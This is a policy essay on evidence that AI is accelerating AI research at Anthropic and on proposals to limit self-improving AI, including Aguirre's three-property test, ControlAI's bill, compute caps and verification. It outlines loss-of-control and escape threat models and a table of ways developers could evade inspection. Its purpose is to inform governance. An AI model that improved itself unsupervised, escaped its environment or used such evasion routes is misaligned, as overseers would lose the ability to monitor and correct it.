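METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's account of the evidence, which included scores for unreleased models, measures of computing use, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The claim that Anthropic made two years' progress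 in one is based on this estimate.

METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause. In its summary, it attributed "a majority" of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's more specific estimate of about 80%, which METR called very uncertain.

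If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI's 80% share of the increase would be about 0.72, and progress without AI would still have been about 1.18 times as fast as before. This 80% is separate from the 80% of code that Claude writes. Salvaggio describes the contribution as help with writing code, but METR's estimate covers AI's use in research and development as a whole.

Anthropic's and METR's conclusions conflict less than they seem to. thezvi reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. In the documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put it at about 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Both of Anthropic's figures fall within METR's confidence interval. A company can also have reached a rate of about 2 in October without having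 sustained it up to September.

They disagree more about how to describe what was already happening. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report of August, which covered events only up to 15 July, "overall understates" the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its safety policy.

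### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would help competitors and show others how to go faster. This is a serious reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, includes METR's warning that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The evidence confused researchers on both sides, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

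METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. It had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and according to thezvi its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress.

Some of the most important data come from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express identifies three of them, which finished training between July and October. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the first, Model 2, scores 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Without results from the unreleased models, one could still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace.

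A single jump in AI progress can happen without much help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's conclusion, based on interviews with the people responsible, that they made the Mythos Preview advances "without significant aid" from the models available at the time. METR says that causes other than AI's help probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. An earlier acceleration coincided with the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds this acceleration in three of four measures. The fourth, a set of programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no change.

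The doubling may also apply mainly to tasks that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's concern that progress on "messy" tasks may have accelerated less. Companies train models directly on problems with checkable answers, so scores on them may rise faster than general usefulness. In one of METR's *Notes* from March 2026, about half of the software changes that passed an automatic test were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

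METR also lists reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and Anthropic's index had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects outside the laboratory.

Employees reported much larger gains than the index shows. In informal polls, those who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered quickly and one person's gain does not carry over to the company as a whole. If the answers were accurate, almost none of the gain in individual work can have carried over to finished models.

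### A doubling is not an explosion

The feedback-loop model shows why progress could double without becoming self-sustaining. Let *g* be the rate of progress that comes from chips, data and people, and let *r* be the strength of the loop. If AI's contribution is *r* times the total rate *G*, then

*G* = *g* + *rG*, so *G* = *g*/(1 − *r*), provided *r* is less than 1.

A loop with a strength of 0.5 doubles the rate of progress but is only halfway to the threshold. On METR's central figures, AI contributes about 0.72 of a total of 1.9, for a strength of about 0.38. Even if progress were three times as fast and AI caused the entire increase, the strength would be only 0.67. These calculations assume that AI contributed nothing before October 2025 and that the loop has had time to take full effect. The results are consistent with the conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues, but they can't rule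 out a stronger loop, because an explosion would also pass through a doubling in its early stages.

A better sign would be whether the rate keeps rising when computing and staff grow at their usual pace. METR saw no significant obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version.

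The kind of work that remains might be an obstacle. Salvaggio points out that many agents working together are usually copies with the same training, and compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. They may keep producing similar ideas when the research needs a different one. At present, people and experiments supply the variety. The comparison gives a reason to doubt that more copies will be enough, but it doesn't rule out training more varied systems.

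### Self-improvement as a matter of degree

A released Claude model with fixed weights does not modify itself, and Anthropic does not claim that any of its models can build a successor alone. In that strict sense, today's systems are still non-self-improving. But the laboratory as a whole, including its staff, computers and models, already uses AI to improve AI on a large scale. Christiano had this case in mind when he doubted that self-modification was a useful category.

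*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that claims about autonomous self-improvement should specify how much people are involved and where. Current figures show this only partly. AI writes most of Anthropic's code and leads about a quarter of its AI research under supervision, while people choose most of the goals and judge whether a line of work has failed. METR was told that most of the acceleration comes from AI assisting researchers, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

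The proposal to avoid self-improving AI would therefore restrict some systems more than others. A weather model or protein predictor can do its job without taking part in AI research, so its developers give up nothing by keeping it out. A general-purpose model that writes software well can also write software for training its successor, so whether it contributes to AI research depends mainly on what its owner allows.

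When a limit on AI's part in developing AI takes effect depends on what it measures. A limit on the share of code written by AI would have taken effect by May 2026, when people still chose nearly all the goals, but one that applied only to fully autonomous development would not have taken effect by November, even though the pace of progress at one leading company had roughly doubled.

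## Proposals to build limited systems instead of AGI, and whether they could hold

A government that wants limited AI instead of AGI needs a rule that inspectors can apply. The two most detailed plans come from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group. Aguirre would restrict a combination of properties, while ControlAI would ban particular abilities, including doing AI research without people.

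### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes AGI as the overlap of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He wants governments to prevent systems that match or exceed the most capable people on all three. He would allow systems that are high on at most two, with oversight in proportion to their power. He calls these "Tool AI", and his use of the term is broader than Karnofsky's because it can include autonomous systems if they are narrow enough.

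A system with all three properties would be hard to stop because it could outthink the people who tried, cope with whatever they did and carry out its plans without their help. It could also replace human workers, and Aguirre expects this to concentrate power and disrupt society even if the system does exactly what its owners want.

The test gives these results for three systems in use:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | In the overlap? |
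|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low: it returns a shape | Low: molecular structures | High at its one task | No |
| Waymo self-driving car | High on the road | Low: driving | High at driving | No |
| Claude as a coding agent | Considerable: it can work for hours between instructions | High | High in many subjects | Close to it, or inside |

Whether Claude passes depends on how it is set up and on what counts as "high". If it answers one question at a time, its autonomy is low and it passes. Any cut-off would also give developers a reason to build just below it. If regulators scored each property from 0 to 10 and treated 8 as high, a system with three scores of 7.9 would pass, although it would be nearly as dangerous as one that failed.

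Aguirre would enforce limits on AI mainly by controlling computing power. Governments would require companies to report how much they use, then cap it. Capping the computing power used to train a model would limit how capable it becomes, and capping the computing power used to run it would limit how fast it works. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the caps through those companies, partly with security features built into the chips.

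Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap on training compute. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after five years a developer could stay within the cap and train a model that would take 32 times the permitted compute today. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but because it limits compute regardless of purpose, it might eventually also block a large weather model.

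He would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers of more limited systems would be protected from this liability. A company facing a 1% chance each year of a $20 billion accident would have an expected cost of $200 million a year, which is a good reason to make its product less autonomous. But no company can pay damages that exceed its assets, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no courts to enforce payment.

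Aguirre proposes requiring something like a licence for the most capable systems. Developers would have to guarantee that a system was safe and controllable before building it. Nobody can currently give such a guarantee for AGI, so the requirement would work as a ban until the science improved. Aguirre accepts this, and thinks humanity may eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems but should first learn how to do so safely.

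### ControlAI's banned abilities

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, build international institutions that keep the restrictions in place, and then develop a science of AI that people can control. It sets four conditions:

1. No AI improves other AI.
2. No AI is able to break out of the environment it runs in.
3. No AI is unbounded, so developers must be able to predict what a system can do.
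4. No AI is general enough to reach superhuman ability across many tasks.

The first condition restricts some systems that Aguirre's test would allow. A program that only designed better AI would be narrow, but *A Narrow Path* would still make it illegal.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the UK, would turn the plan into criminal law. It defines a superintelligent system as one able to cause serious damage to national security by neutralising or getting round the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The bill lists four abilities as signs that a system is approaching this point: breaking into computers, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Each counts only if the system can do it with little or no meaningful human direction.

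As precautions against improving these abilities, developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding models for using the abilities, and identify other skills that might transfer to them. Identifying those skills would be difficult, since fine-tuning experiments give little basis for predicting transfer. A model that gets better at finding mistakes in its own programs, for example, will probably also get better at finding security holes in other people's.

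The bill would also make it an offence to work on AI that does a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or strongly influences the goals, designs or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage.

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to find a better way to train a model. Overnight, the agent invents and tests 50 training recipes and keeps the best. Nobody approved the recipes, so the engineer may have broken the law. If the agent had listed the recipes first and she had approved them before going home, the work would probably have been legal, even though the agent would have kept the same recipe. Requiring approval gives her a chance to object, but this only helps if she understands the list. After six months of harmless lists, she may approve the next one without reading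 it.

Google's chip-layout program, AlphaChip, might be illegal too, because the bill covers AI that designs or optimises specialised hardware for training other AI. A court would have to decide whether laying out a chip counts as a "substantial" part of AI research. AlphaChip would easily pass Aguirre's test.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Individuals would face a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally order the model destroyed. Out-Law also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was expected to introduce a similar bill in the United States, where it would face a Republican majority opposed to such limits.

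### The 2026 calls to limit self-improvement

Governments have so far agreed on much less. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents and explore creating an international institution that could verify standards and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds.

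The world leaders who called for global oversight of frontier AI models do not mention self-improvement. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that their call is not binding and sets no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that the call also does not directly propose a slowdown.

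A week later, FLI's policy director responded with a more specific demand. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) urges countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel credits the demand to Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief. Brakel also wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and he opposes any deal that would shield AI companies from liability.

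OpenAI had already made a milder proposal in June, according to *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint*. The company wanted CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, to treat self-improvement as "an urgent priority" and develop independent assessments to keep policymakers informed. It also wanted federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks. A government could learn from the assessments that a feedback loop was getting stronger, but they would not stop it.

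Brakel's short statement does not define self-improvement, so it is unclear whether a limit would restrict today's coding agents or only a future AI that builds its successor without human involvement.

Aguirre, in *At the threshold*, offers a more detailed scale. He divides the feedback loop in AI development into stages that take less and less time:

| Stage | Time per round | What slows it down |
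|---|---|---|
| AI's success attracts investment in better hardware | Years | Building hardware |
| People do research with AI's help | 1–2 years | Complex training runs |
| AI produces training data | Months | Checking the data's quality |
| AI builds its own tools | Days to weeks | Fitting the software together |
| Groups of AI systems find better ways to work together | Hours to weeks | The speed at which the models run |
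| AI improves itself autonomously | Unknown | Unknown |

The speed at which AI systems change matters because supervision takes time. An inspector who visits a laboratory once a month can examine every new model if the laboratory produces one a year. If the laboratory's agents improve their own tools every day, she will find about 30 new versions at each visit, and all but the first will have been built by tools she has not examined. A rule could therefore limit the pace of unsupervised changes instead of banning AI's help with development altogether.

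### What researchers could aim for instead

Two proposals address AI researchers more than governments. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, want laboratories to stop trying to remove people from AI research. They argue that AI became good at programming because developers worked hard to improve that skill, and that similar effort could make it good at collaborating with researchers. Developers would create tests and training data for skills such as choosing a problem with a person, designing an experiment together and working out why it failed.

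Proponents of having people and AI do research together expect it to be faster as well as safer. Past breakthroughs took researchers years of dead ends, and people and AI are currently good at different things, so a mixed team might find the next breakthrough sooner than either alone. People would also understand the work as it progressed and could steer it.

Co-improvement is not a proposal for limited AI, however, because Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, expect it to result in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. They also expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, which would weaken the case for teams of people and AI. If human mistakes come to hold back AI research, as they came to decide games in advanced chess, laboratories will keep people involved only if they value control enough to accept slower progress, or if a law requires it. The paper reports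 no experiment that compares a mixed team with agents working alone.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a goal because they think it leads to bad science. Researchers use the term as if they agreed on its meaning, but they disagree about which abilities matter and for whom. A vague goal also makes it hard to say what result would count as failure.

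One problem they describe is the "goal lottery", in which a goal wins because of money or luck instead of merit. For example, researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to avoid deciding what it is for, making those decisions more expensive later. A hospital that buys a general-purpose assistant may put off deciding which tasks it should do and how to measure its mistakes.

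They recommend many specific goals, several approaches to each, and a wider range of people involved in choosing. This would probably direct more money to specialised systems and could help show what those systems can do with serious investment. But it would not stop a company from pursuing AGI. A conference can influence what academics study, but the largest AI companies have their own money and reasons to want a general product.

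### How a permitted model becomes an agent

Aguirre's test allows a highly intelligent general-purpose model as long as its autonomy is low. But autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add. Aguirre writes that developers can turn language models into agents with "wrappers", software much like Tallinn's master program. He gives a 90% chance that known techniques of this kind will bring AI to human-level agency. Companies also have a strong economic reason to use them, as Gwern argued.

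Unreliable models make poor agents, which offers some protection. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task only 12% of the time. This rises to 54% at 97% accuracy per step, and to 82% at 99%. But a developer who makes the model more accurate, perhaps only to give users better answers, also improves every agent wrapper built on it. A model could therefore move towards the forbidden overlap even if nobody is working on its autonomy.

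A government could regulate how companies connect models to other systems. This might work for a model that stays on its developer's computers, where the developer can block long chains of actions. It would not work for a model that anyone can download, so that model's generality or intelligence would have to be limited before release.

### Defining and checking a ban

Critics of *A Narrow Path* particularly attacked its first condition, which forbids AI from playing a major role in improving AI but allows trivial help, such as correcting typos. Much ordinary work falls in between. Many programmers now ask an AI to write a function and then edit the result. They could have written it themselves more slowly, so it is unclear when the AI's role becomes "major". Depending on how strictly the rule is drawn, it would either stop a lot of harmless work or stop very little at all.

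The plan's defenders answered that the rule applies only to "found systems", which mathematical optimisation produces, and not to programs that people write, so it spares most ordinary software. But one commenter pointed out that training finds ChatGPT's weights through this kind of optimisation, so the definition seems to cover nearly every useful AI system today. It would also cover AlphaFold, so it does not separate dangerous AI from the rest.

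The same problem affects less ambitious proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that a proposed US framework relies on measurements of recursive self-improvement and loss of control, which there are no agreed ways to make. Under the framework, CAISI would develop them later, together with the companies it would be measuring. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* acknowledges that no specific law limits what leading laboratories may do with systems that result from self-improvement, but opposes such standards for now, doubting that policymakers could design good ones.

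Even a well-defined limit has to be checked, and some limits are much easier to check than others:

| Limit | What an inspector could examine | How a developer might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Chip sales and data-centre records | Use more efficient methods |
| Ban on an ability, such as hacking | Test results for the finished model | Add the ability later with further training |
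| Limit on autonomy | Records of the model's actions and who approved them | Have someone approve everything without reading it |
| Ban on autonomous AI research | Research records inside the company | Credit the AI's choices to a researcher |

Computing is the easiest to check because it needs physical chips. Under ControlAI's bill, large suppliers would keep a register of who uses their computing, how much and, as far as they know, for what. If a company split one training run among ten suppliers, an inspector could notice by adding up the computing recorded in their registers. Research methods leave no such trace, because an improvement in training might be a few lines of code, and an inspector cannot tell from reading them whether a person or an AI thought of them.

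Enforcing a ban on self-improvement would depend on access to AI companies' records and staff. Governments could protect employees who report violations, or station inspectors inside the laboratories. These measures would be easier to apply to a few large companies at home than to a secret project in another country.

### Competitors who do not stop

A developer that limits itself may lose to one that does not. Aguirre replies that winning the race is worth less than the competitors think, because AGI would take power for itself instead of giving it to its builders. Whether this argument would persuade a competitor to stop depends on what the others are doing.

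Suppose two countries can each build AGI or stay with limited systems. If both stay limited, each gets a benefit of 6. A country that builds AGI and keeps control of it gets 10, while the other gets 2. If the builder loses control, both get 0. Let *p* be the chance that the builder keeps control.

1. If the rival stays limited, building AGI is worth 10*p* on average, so it beats staying limited only when *p* is above 0.6.
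2. If the rival builds AGI, staying limited is worth 2*p*.
3. If both build and each is equally likely to finish first, building is worth (10*p* + 2*p*)/2 = 6*p*, which is always more than 2*p*.

At *p* = 0.5, each country prefers limited systems if it trusts the other to do the same, since 6 is more than 5. If it does not trust the other, it prefers to race, since 3 is more than 1. The countries therefore need to be able to check on each other, even if both are persuaded that AGI is dangerous. But if a race cut the chance of control to less than a third of *p*, a country would do better to stay limited even when its rival did not.

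This is why supporters emphasize verification. In a letter that Fortune (2026) reported in July, AI company staff asked for ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. According to Fortune, many people have long believed a pause would give China an advantage, and some experts propose an agreement like those on nuclear weapons. The Straits Times reports that on 20 September senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety, though this is still far from establishing inspections.

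An agreement might attract countries that do not fear losing control of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that a halt would also reduce mass unemployment caused by AI, the misuse of powerful systems and international instability. These concerns could make building AGI less valuable even to a country confident of controlling it.

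Limited systems also reduce what a country would lose by giving up AGI. It could still have excellent weather forecasts and protein predictors, but it would lose more in fields where general-purpose models are now the best, such as mathematics and programming.

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz considers limited AI as an option if the world neither agrees to slow down nor learns to align arbitrarily powerful AI in time. He draws on Adam Shimi's description of the alignment problem, in which AI is dangerous because its impact has no known limit and people cannot interrupt it. A system whose impact has a known limit, or one that people can reliably stop, would make the problem easier. But a bounded system doesn't protect people from a careless developer's unbounded one unless it also helps them defend themselves.

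### Is there a runaway to prevent?

Some critics think the effort is unnecessary. In the online magazine Persuasion, a computing veteran replied to an article in which ControlAI's Andrea Miotti called for a treaty to ban superintelligence. The critic supports regulating AI but rejects the idea that it is about to run out of control.

He first argues that intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale, so it makes little sense to talk of machines passing the human level. This is a fair objection to imprecise claims about superintelligence, but ControlAI's bill does not depend on such a scale. It forbids systems that could overcome the state's defences, and a system could do that while still being poor at music or conversation.

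He next argues that self-improvement is nothing new, since programs have translated and improved other programs since the early days of computing, and telling a chatbot what to do in English is just the latest step. This is true of tools that translate a person's instructions, such as compilers, but a compiler does not decide which experiment to run next or propose a better design for compilers. AI agents now do some of this work in AI research, and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled suggests that the help is substantial.

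He also argues that improvement cannot accelerate forever, because nearly all real processes reach a steady state. He is very likely right, but an AI that levelled off at a thousand times today's ability could still be uncontrollable. The feedback-loop calculations support the critic better, because they suggest that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

His strongest point is that restrictions might deprive people of tools they need against pandemics or climate change, since the same AI that could help design a virus could also help design a vaccine. This is an argument against banning AI for biology. It is a weaker objection to Aguirre's proposal, which would allow powerful tools for designing vaccines. But if general-purpose systems turned out to be much better at vaccine design than those tools, the proposal would still deprive people of that improvement.

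### What people say they want

Aguirre thinks the main thing missing is political will. He says the great majority of people want AI companies to slow down and take more care, and reject systems that would outsmart and replace them. People could sincerely say this and still object to losing a general-purpose assistant they use every day. Their answers also depend heavily on wording, since more people will reject "AI that replaces you at work" than "AI that could cure cancer", even if both descriptions fit the same system.

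In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, one signatory describes a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and widespread public consent. More than 800 prominent people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. The signatures show that the idea has serious supporters, but not what share of researchers agree, because nobody counted those who declined to sign.

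ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* reports that over 20 British parliamentarians publicly backed the group's campaign in less than three months, more than one in three of those it briefed. This is a high share for a new campaign, but politicians who agree to a briefing may already be sympathetic. Publicly supporting binding regulation is also a much smaller commitment than voting for a law that could send a company's engineers to prison.

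A survey could test the proposal more directly by asking a random sample to choose between two futures. In one, companies sell specialised tools for medicine, science and transport, but general-purpose assistants get no better. In the other, general-purpose systems keep improving, with whatever benefits and risks that brings. Asking respondents how much they would pay for their choice, or which products they would give up for it, would show whether their preference was strong enough to keep a law limiting general-purpose systems in place once another country had a better assistant.
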